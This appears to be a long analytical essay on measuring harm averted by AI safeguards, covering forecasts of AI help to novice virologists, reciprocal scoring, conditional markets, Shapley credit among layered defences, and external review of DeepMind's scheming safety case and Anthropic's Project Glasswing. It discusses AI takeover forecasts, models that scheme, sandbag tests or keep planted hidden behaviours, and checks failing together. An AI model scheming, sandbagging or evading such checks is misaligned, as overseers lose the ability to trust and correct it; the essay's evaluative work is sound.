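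Active Site tested the idea in its 2025 laboratory trial by asking the institute to collect forecasts before the results were in. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what share of novices would complete the three core tasks.

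| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their own techniques are for a beginner, though the survey can't confirm that. The gap between groups is also uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The ranking held in just over three quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data.

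The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them saw the trial results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That change looks small for people who had overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold, but there are some good reasons for it. The question included accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices and chatbots. It also concerned 2028, while the trial tested models from mid-2025. A forecaster who attributed most of the risk to accidents and future models had little reason to change their estimate.

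Survey participants also said in advance how they would react to a later trial with newer models, which is a better safeguard against excuses. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median outbreak estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. If a new trial produces such a result, anyone who leaves their estimate at 0.2% will have to explain why they changed their mind about what the trial means. After seeing the first results, participants expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

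### Whether accuracy on a link earns trust on the whole

The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18% beforehand, compared with 0.3% for all 77 people. This is weak support for a lower figure, because estimates varied very widely within each group. The middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1% among all 77, and from 0.01% to 0.725% among the most accurate 15.

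The results of a larger tournament were less encouraging. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity, some for the next few years and others for as far ahead as 2100. Once 38 of the 172 questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks.

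Skill also varied by subject. The superforecasters, who came closest on the laboratory trial, had done worse than the experts at predicting AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of AI predictions, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

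Scores on rare disasters can also mislead, because someone who always dismisses danger will have an excellent record until a disaster occurs. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

A forecaster who correctly predicts how much AI helps novices with laboratory work deserves more trust on that question, and perhaps a little more on related ones, such as how well a novice could follow a protocol. The correct prediction is almost no evidence that the forecaster can estimate how many people want to start an epidemic. It is fairer to use a prediction's score to correct the specific assumption it tested. If a forecaster assumed that AI would double novices' success rate and a trial finds no effect, other people can recalculate the danger, provided the forecaster published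 every step of the calculation.

### Reciprocal scoring

Another remedy is to score predictions against other people's answers in place of the missing outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for accurately predicting the other group's median. If forecasters expect the others to research the question and answer honestly, their best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the truth.

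In the mathematical model behind the method, a forecaster cares about being right (with weight α) and about a prize for matching the others (with weight π). The best forecast to submit is a weighted average:

f = (α × T + π × F) ÷ (α + π)

T is the forecaster's own estimate of the truth, and F is what they expect the others to answer. If everyone's information is independent and unbiased, F equals T, and the forecaster reports T.

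In a first experiment, 1,284 online volunteers predicted ten outcomes that would soon be known, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The matching group's central estimates were about as accurate as the accuracy group's, but its full ranges were slightly less accurate. It did better than the lottery group on both.

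In the second experiment, which dealt with counterfactuals, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under current policy and under 13 alternatives. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the best option, which combined free masks, a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order, to prevent just over 40,000 deaths that year.

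Nobody can check the estimate of 40,000, but the forecast for current policy can be compared with what happened. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. That error was more than twice the estimated effect of the best policy. The policy estimates could still be good, because if the forecasts for current policy and for an alternative were wrong by the same amount, the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Later studies supported the forecasts that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings would do relatively little, but several found that stay-at-home orders had weaker effects than forecast.

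Karger and colleagues warn that the method can go wrong if forecasters adjust for what they think are other people's biases, ignore private information, make little effort, or collude with a friend on the other team. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven (37%) admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

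Private information is the most serious of these problems for AI safeguards. Suppose an employee has read a company's logs and thinks that the risk without its classifiers is 2%, but expects outsiders to answer 0.4%. If the prize matters three times as much to the employee as the truth:

f = (1 × 2% + 3 × 0.4%) ÷ 4 = 0.8%

The person who knows most has a reason to report less than half of what they believe. The paper's remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help with logs that outsiders aren't allowed to read.

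The method also rewards forecasters for agreeing even when they are all wrong in the same way. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that markets settled by traders' own predictions reward honest reporting only if the traders share a common prior, so that they would agree if they had the same evidence. Forecasters whose estimates of outbreak risk differ by a factor of 200 probably don't share one. Reciprocal scoring can still show what careful people think about H0 and how far they disagree, but it can't show that they are right.

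### Conditional markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 4 cents suggests a 4% chance. A conditional market also sets a condition and refunds everybody if it isn't met. People could trade contracts on a catastrophe in two such markets, one conditional on a company keeping its classifiers and the other on the company removing them. The difference between the two prices looks like an estimate of averted harm.

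It usually isn't one, because companies don't keep or remove safeguards at random. Suppose a model is either dangerous or fairly harmless, with equal chances, and the classifiers halve the risk in both cases. The company will learn which it is and act accordingly:

| | Dangerous model | Fairly harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk with classifiers | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly risk without classifiers | 2% | 0.2% |
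| Chance that the company keeps them | 90% | 10% |

Traders who know all this will work out the two prices as follows:

risk if the company keeps them = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.91%

risk if the company removes them = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%

The classifiers halve the risk, but the market makes them appear to more than double it. This happens even though every trader is rational and both prices are correct. The prices reflect how dangerous the world is likely to be given whether the company kept its classifiers, and a company that kept them has probably found a dangerous model. Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. They avoid it by telling forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and nothing else changes, but a market can't do this because it can only pay out on what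 actually happens.

Letting the market make the decision does not solve this problem. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a market on two coins. The coin with the higher-priced contract gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A trader should pay more for B, because the contract will pay out if B always lands heads, and if other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

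The economist Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of such markets, replied under the post that prices converge on whichever estimate wins bets, and that decision-makers should use the same estimate. His reply doesn't help with measuring averted harm, which is by definition a causal quantity, even if it is right about decisions. Another commenter argued that the distortion mainly affects options that look unlikely to be chosen. If so, the market price for removing bioweapons classifiers from a leading model would be among the least reliable.

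Randomisation makes it possible to reward honest predictions even when they guide a decision. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that a market used to guide a decision strictly rewards honest reports only if every option has some chance of being picked. That chance can be small. In *Replication Markets* (2020), a plan for betting on whether scientific results will hold up, researchers repeat a random 5% of the studies, and the payoffs on those are multiplied by 20.

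A company could do the same with a fraud filter by switching it off for a random 5% of users, but then it could count the fraud in both groups and wouldn't need the market. For biological weapons, it would have to promise to remove its classifiers if that option were drawn in a lottery, which no responsible company would do. Even then, at the experts' estimate of 1.25%, the year without safeguards would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe.

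### Christiano's three-year warning

Very large probabilities are easier to test. On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

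This prediction specifies a harm and a period but gives the risk only as "high", not as a probability. Christiano did give a conditional probability, saying the risk is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. A week later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

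Suppose no takeover has happened by November 2029. If developers went as fast as they could, that result counts against the 50% forecast. It shifts the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2 to 1, in favour of a sceptic who had said 1%. The epidemic forecasts would need centuries of data to produce a similar shift. If governments slowed development, the forecast's condition was not met, so the result does not test it.

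The forecast is hard to assess if development stays fast, companies greatly improve their monitoring and security, and no catastrophe happens. Christiano's supporters could credit the safeguards, and critics could reply that the danger was imaginary. The forecast doesn't settle this disagreement because it is conditional on the speed of development but doesn't specify the safeguards.

A safeguard condition would fix this, and the pause Christiano supports could serve as one. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). An entry could put the risk by 9 November 2029 at 50% if developers keep their present security, and at a lower figure, such as 20%, if they all pause until outside inspectors have approved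 their security. The entry would also have to define a pause and name the inspectors.

If developers never paused, a quiet 2029 would count against the 50% forecast. If they did pause, it would be modest evidence that the pause worked rather than that it was useless, by 1.6 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.5). It would still favour the sceptic's 1% forecast over both of those explanations.

Christiano would also need a way to get credit for a correct forecast, since a takeover might leave nobody to give it. He told the Toronto audience that the field had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad", but he said this after those things had happened. If he listed what he expects to see in 2027, and how likely each thing would be if the danger were real and if it weren't, people could start scoring the forecast two years before its deadline.

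## Dividing credit among several defences

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help has to get past several defences. The model may refuse to answer, the AI company may notice the conversations and ban the account, a DNA-synthesis company may reject the order, and the police may make an arrest. If no attack happens, the people behind each defence can say that theirs averted one. They might mean that their defence was the one that stopped the attacker, that the attack would have succeeded without it, or that it would have been enough by itself, and one of these can be true when the others are false.

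### Two fires and two rocks

The usual way to check a causal claim is the "but for" test, under which X caused Y only if Y would not have happened without X. The formula for averted harm, H0 − H1, applies this test to a safeguard. The test works well when there is only one defence, but it can fail when there are backups.

Suppose two people independently start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. The damage is overdetermined. The house would have burned without the first fire and also without the second, so under the "but for" test neither fire caused the damage. Similarly, if a model's refusal and a DNA company's screening would each have stopped an attacker, removing only one would not have let the attack succeed. The test therefore gives neither safeguard credit, even though together they prevented the attack.

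The UK Supreme Court discussed the two fires in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021). Some businesses had insurance against losses caused by disease within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed its March 2020 restrictions even if there had been no COVID-19 within any one of these 25-mile circles. That was probably true of every circle, as it takes about 20 to cover England. But the insurers' argument implied that the cases in each circle did not cause the restrictions, even though all the cases together did. The court rejected the argument and treated all the cases of COVID-19 as equal causes, while accepting that the "but for" test gives the right answer in the vast majority of disputes.

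Pre-emption is a different kind of redundancy, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup can. In an example from Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers. Defences against AI misuse often work like this, because a person whom the model refuses to help may never place a DNA order that a screener could block.

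The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's 1973 attempt to repair the test by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. This works if Billy only stands ready and puts his rock down when he sees Suzy throw. The bottle's breaking then depends on Suzy's rock in mid-flight, which depends on her throw. It fails if both have thrown, because Billy's rock is also on its way the whole time.

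*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer definition that handles this case. An investigator may hold some facts as they really were and ask what removing the suspected cause would change. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock hit nothing and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an "actual cause". Under the same definition, neither of the two fires is a cause by itself, but the pair is. Lewis makes a similar point in *Causation As Influence*, where he says that even if it is unclear whether either of two redundant causes counts as a cause, their combination does.

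This definition identifies which defence stopped the attack, but it doesn't measure how much difference that defence made. It also requires a complete model of what would have led to what, and nobody has one for a terrorist's plans. Woydt and colleagues take the model as given, and their method for listing every cause was practical for models with up to 15 variables.

### One hundred attempts

Dividing credit is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack and all of them would succeed if nothing stood in their way. The model's refusals would stop 90% of them, account monitoring 80%, and DNA-order screening 50%. Suppose also that the defences are independent, so that getting past one makes a person neither more nor less likely to get past another. Then:

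100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

One attempt succeeds, and the three defences together avert 99. The next table sorts the attempts by which defences would have stopped them.

| Defences that would have stopped the attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|
| All three | 36 |
| Refusals and monitoring only | 36 |
| Refusals and screening only | 9 |
| Monitoring and screening only | 4 |
| Refusals only | 9 |
| Monitoring only | 4 |
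| Screening only | 1 |
| None | 1 |

One way to assign credit is to count the attacks each defence would have stopped by itself. That gives 90 for refusals, 80 for monitoring and 50 for screening, a total of 220 averted attacks out of 100 attempts. The total is too high because 85 of the attempts are counted two or three times.

Another way is to remove one defence, leave the others in place, and count the extra successes:

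without refusals: 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 succeed, 9 more than now

without monitoring: 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 succeed, 4 more than now

without screening: 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 succeed, 1 more than now

These credits add up to only 14, the number of attempts that exactly one defence would have stopped. For the other 85, at least one backup was available, so no defence gets credit for them under the "but for" test.

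The Shapley value divides credit for all 99 stopped attempts among the defences. The rule adds the defences one at a time and credits each with the extra attempts it stops. A defence gets more credit if it is added early, so the rule averages each defence's credit over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Refusals | Monitoring | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, monitoring, screening | 90 | 8 | 1 |
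| Refusals, screening, monitoring | 90 | 4 | 5 |
| Monitoring, refusals, screening | 18 | 80 | 1 |
| Monitoring, screening, refusals | 9 | 80 | 10 |
| Screening, refusals, monitoring | 45 | 4 | 50 |
| Screening, monitoring, refusals | 9 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 43.5 | 36 | 19.5 |

In this example there is a shortcut that gives the same answer. Take each averted attempt and divide the credit for it equally among the defences that would have stopped it. Refusals get all of the 9 attempts that only they would have stopped, half of the 45 that they share with one other defence, and a third of the 36 that all three would have stopped:

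9 + 22.5 + 12 = 43.5

Incident records would roughly match the top row of the table of orders, because attackers usually encounter the model first and the DNA company last. The figures in that row, 90, 8 and 1, add up to 99, but that doesn't make them a fair division, because they depend on the order. Screening gets only 1 because it comes last. If attackers had to order their DNA before they could talk to the model, the same screening would get 50.

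Each set of figures is useful for something different:

| Method | Refusals | Monitoring | Screening | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 90 | 80 | 50 | 220 | Choosing a defence if there can be only one |
| First to act | 90 | 8 | 1 | 99 | Describing what happened |
| Removal | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 | Deciding whether to keep a defence |
| Shapley value | 43.5 | 36 | 19.5 | 99 | Sharing praise or cost |

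The Shapley values are a reasonable basis for dividing the bill if governments and companies want to split it by what each of the three defences contributes. They are a poor guide to whether to keep screening, because screening's share is 19.5 but removing it would let through only one more attack.

Removal figures can also mislead because each holds only while the other defences stay in place. Removing screening lets through only one extra attack, but that doubles the number that succeed. With screening gone, removing monitoring lets through 8 more attacks instead of 4. If three managers each saw a small removal figure and cut their own defence, they might expect 15 attacks to succeed, but all 100 would. A real removal figure would also have to allow for displacement, since someone whom one model refuses can try another.

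### When defences fail together

The figure of one successful attack depends on independence. Suppose instead that 5 of the 100 attempts come from an actor who can defeat all three defences, and the other 95 face the same odds as before:

5 + 95 × 0.01 = 5.95

About six attacks now succeed instead of one, but the number averted drops only from 99 to 94, and every credit figure in the last table drops by the same 5%. Someone who looked only at the credits would hardly notice that successful attacks had risen sixfold.

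More layers of the same kind would not help much. In the original example, a fourth independent defence that stopped 90% of attempts would have cut successes from 1 to 0.1. Here it cuts them from 5.95 to about 5.1, because the capable actor gets past it too.

Several defences can fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common cause of failure. It could be an unusually skilled attacker, an insider who controls several systems, or a mistaken assumption that the designers of every layer shared. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids a closed model's refusals and its account monitoring in one step, but may still have to get an order past a DNA company's screening.

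Testing each defence separately won't reveal a common cause of failure. If the three defences stop 90%, 80% and 50% of the same 100 attempts, the number that get past all three could be anything from 0 to 10. It is 10 if every attempt that gets past the refusals also gets past the other two defences. To find the actual number, testers have to attack all three together.

The combined effect of the defences is easier to verify than each one's share of it. An investigator needs only the number of successes expected with no defences and the number with all of them in place. In the example these are 100 and 6, so the defences averted 94, whether or not they were independent and regardless of which ones were responsible. The first number is hard to estimate, as any baseline is.

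Calculating a Shapley value requires the number of successes under every combination of defences. Three defences have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, but only one combination exists in the real world at a time. A company can test some of the others by switching its own classifiers on and off in mock attacks, but it can't switch off the police. Even results for every combination would not show that Shapley values are the correct shares, because the choice of rule depends on what people want the shares for.

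### What is known about AI defences

Official descriptions of AI safeguards usually treat the layers as independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, others still work. It compares this approach to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which can together reduce infections substantially although none is fully effective. The layers it describes extend beyond the model to controls on the materials for a biological attack. The report also finds little evidence on how well AI safeguards work across real uses.

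AI developers describe their approach similarly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts defences into changes to the model itself, monitoring and filtering around it, and measures in wider society. The Forum recommends combining imperfect layers with "uncorrelated failure modes", but doesn't say which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

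Both documents treat independence as an aim or as part of a definition, but neither measures it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* applies the idea to the danger that an AI system might have harmful aims. It proposes about half a dozen "largely-independent" ways to detect such aims, including examining the model's internal workings and monitoring it after release. The essay accepts that success is not guaranteed and recommends experiments to find where several checks might fail together. It also describes how developers could accidentally create a common cause of failure by retraining a model each time it fails a check and then running the same checks again. After enough rounds, they may have selected a model that passes the checks but is still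 dangerous. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for shared causes of failure among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. To show why this matters, they consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

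They then judge which techniques would be vulnerable under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Five of the seven conditions threaten three of the cheapest techniques: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Other pairs of techniques overlap much less. For example, training models by having them debate each other and directly adjusting a model's internal representations have only one clear weakness in common, the risk that a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere.

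Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table records judgements, not failure rates. But they cite a 2024 experiment in which three standard training methods combined failed to remove a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. Their analysis leaves out monitoring and access controls, so it provides little evidence on whether those would catch behaviour that training failed to remove.

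*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, protect and test software, cites a comparison of many pairs of models in which more capable models had more correlated errors. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves. If a company builds its classifier from the same underlying model as its chatbot, both may overlook the same dangerous request. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore recommends spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

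In the ChatGPT lapse of 2025, one layer of defence worked after another had failed. OpenAI banned users whom the model had failed to refuse, but only after they had received the answers.

This evidence suggests that layers inside one AI company are more likely to fail together than, say, a classifier and a DNA company's order checks. It doesn't show how often real attackers get past several layers at once, which determines whether the true figure in a case like the example is closer to one success or to ten.

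The expert forecasts of epidemic risk also cover several defences at once, so the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% is the predicted effect of all three measures combined. If an AI company credited the whole drop to its jailbreak protection and a DNA company credited it to its screening, they would count the same benefit twice.

### Who counts as a defence

One objection to Shapley values is that they depend on how people draw up the list of defences. Suppose the refusals in the example really consist of two layers, training that stops 80% of attempts and a classifier that stops 50%. Together they still stop 90%, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Listing them separately changes the shares:

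| Defence | Refusals listed as one defence | Refusals listed as two |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 43.5 | 49.5 (32 + 17.5) |
| Monitoring | 36 | 32 |
| Screening | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 99 | 99 |

Refusals gain six averted attacks only because the list has changed. A company could therefore gain credit by describing its own safeguards in finer detail than everyone else's. Adding an omitted defence reduces the credit for refusals. If police would independently stop half of all attempts, including them raises the total averted only from 99 to 99.5, but lowers the share for refusals, listed as one defence, from 43.5 to 36.

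This objection is a good reason to publish every Shapley value with the list of defences used to calculate it. The joint total stays at 99 however finely someone divides the refusals. Removal figures are also less affected, provided it is clear what is being removed. Switching off the whole refusal system lets through 9 more attacks under either list.

### Comparisons that go in a circle

A deeper objection concerns the use of counterfactuals to compare more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, consider the idea that a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better on the alternative. They show that counting harmed patients can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis, which has not yet made them ill, have three options:

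| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One sixth die, five sixths still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs, half recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs, one sixth recover without side effects |

The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, disease resistant to strong antibiotics, disease resistant to weak antibiotics, latent disease and recovery. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones,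 which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

The circle appears because the count ignores how much better or worse each patient does. Sawant and Stensrud recommend scoring the outcomes and comparing averages, which can't produce a circle. If the six outcomes are scored from 1 to 6, all three options in the example average 3.5.

Their objection applies to a regulator who compares three packages of safeguards by counting the incidents each would have made better or worse. The regulator could prefer the second package to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Comparing expected deaths under each package would avoid this circle. The objection does not undermine the subtraction H0 − H1, as long as both terms are expected totals, such as deaths. It also does not affect the 100 attempts, because each one either succeeds or fails, and no circle can arise with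 only two possible outcomes.

Sawant and Stensrud also point out that a trial never shows what would have happened to the same patient under both treatments, so the results for strong antibiotics are consistent with anywhere from half to two thirds of patients benefiting. Similarly, separate tests of the three defences measure how often each one works, but not whether it works on the same attempts as the others, so the number of successful attacks could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

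### How to report shared credit

Anyone who reports averted harm from several defences should give the joint effect first, because it has the best chance of being checked. Next should come the effect of removing each defence while the others stay, since that is what an official needs when deciding whether to keep one. A division of credit should come last, if at all, with the method and the full list of defences. For the version of the example with the capable actor, the report would read:

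- **Joint effect:** Refusals, monitoring and screening together averted 94 of 100 attacks, and 6 succeeded.
- **Removal:** About 9 more attacks would have succeeded without refusals, 4 more without monitoring, and 1 more without screening.
- **Division of credit:** By Shapley value, counting only these three defences, refusals get 41 of the averted attacks, monitoring 34 and screening 19.

A company with evidence only for the joint effect should publish the first line and leave out the other two.

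## Review by people trying to refute the claim

A company can divide credit fairly among its defences and still be wrong about the total, because it chose the evidence and has an interest in the result. Adversarial review gives the claim to people who are trying to refute it. Like the company, they can't observe H0, but they can find out which parts of the claim are supported by evidence and which are guesses.

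### How the procedure works

A full review has five steps:

1. The claimant writes down the claim, every step of the argument for it, and the evidence for each step.
2. Reviewers who gain something by finding faults list the ways in which the claim could be false.
3. The claimant answers each objection with evidence, concedes it and changes the claim, or leaves it open.
4. The reviewers say whether each answer satisfies them.
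5. Someone other than the claimant publishes the whole exchange, including the points on which they still disagree.

Suppose a company says that its classifier stopped 40 people from building weapons. A reviewer objects that some of them may have been students. The company checks, finds that 25 were doing coursework, and cuts its claim to 15. The reviewer then objects that those 15 could have used another company's model. The company has no evidence either way, so it leaves this objection open and publishes a much weaker claim that it can defend: "we refused 15 people with suspicious aims and don't know what they did next".

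Reviewers whom the claimant pays may approve too easily, as has happened with forest carbon credits. Paying them for every objection would encourage trivial ones. It would probably work better to pay only for objections that a third party upholds, and to pay most for those that change the conclusion.

### What a safety case gives reviewers to attack

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the developer has to write out each step, a critic can point to any step that fails.

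In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't want. The argument had two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
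2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this for three months, working from public documents. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

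DeepMind's case lacked much of what the reviewers wanted. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The published paper also had no full analysis of how the model could cause harm, and gave no date or event after which the case would stop being valid.

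The reviewers also challenged the first step directly, by looking for severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents. They show that one approved change can do enormous damage, but not that a saboteur could easily get such a change approved.

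On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The reviewers tried weighing the evidence with likelihood ratios but published no numbers because the inputs were too subjective.

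DeepMind may have intended the case as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a decision to release the model, although they could not establish whether it had influenced that decision. They also praised it as unusually explicit. A vaguer document would have given them less to criticise, so a developer that publishes a detailed case can look worse than one that publishes nothing. The review stopped after one round of objections, so it doesn't show how many of them DeepMind could have answered.

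### Project Glasswing as a chain of six links

Nobody has put a claim of averted catastrophe through the full procedure, but critics have examined one in public for months. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

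Anthropic describes the project as giving defenders a head start, not as averting a catastrophe. The claim that it averted one is true only if all six links below hold. The baseline is what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, so that attackers and defenders got it on the same day.

| Link | What review has done so far |
|---|---|
| The flaws are real | Largely settled for the sample that outside firms checked, but not for the rest |
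| They are severe | Corrected downwards |
| They are new | Found exceptions, but no overall rate |
| Their owners patched them | Established that most reported flaws have no known patch, though the counts conflict |
| Attackers would otherwise have found them in time | Produced only indirect evidence |
| Attackers would have used them to do great harm | Not reached |

### Whether the flaws are real and severe

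Two sets of findings often get mixed up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Most came from the partners' searches of their own software, and outsiders cannot check the total. Separately, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. This scan produced 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical.

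Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% (1,094) were both real and at least high in severity. Anthropic projected that the scan had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws. That projection assumes the checked findings were typical of the rest. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of the remaining 4,450 were real and severe, to 5,544, if all of them were.

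By 2 November the scan had produced 37,966 candidates. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. This percentage includes flaws already reported and flaws that the people who maintain the software don't intend to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms may have made mistakes and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

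Maintainers can be harder to convince. In November, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from a new Anthropic scanning service that the curl team had asked to join. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that of the first 34, the team decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had not yet decided on nine. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt the 94.2%.

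The comparison is not quite fair. The new service leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves, while the 94.2% comes from findings that a firm had already reviewed. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, points out in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic had itself rated 44 of the 45 as low and the other as medium. The easy flaws were probably already gone, since curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. But the result is a good reason not to apply the 94.2% to the roughly 31,600 candidates that no firm has reviewed.

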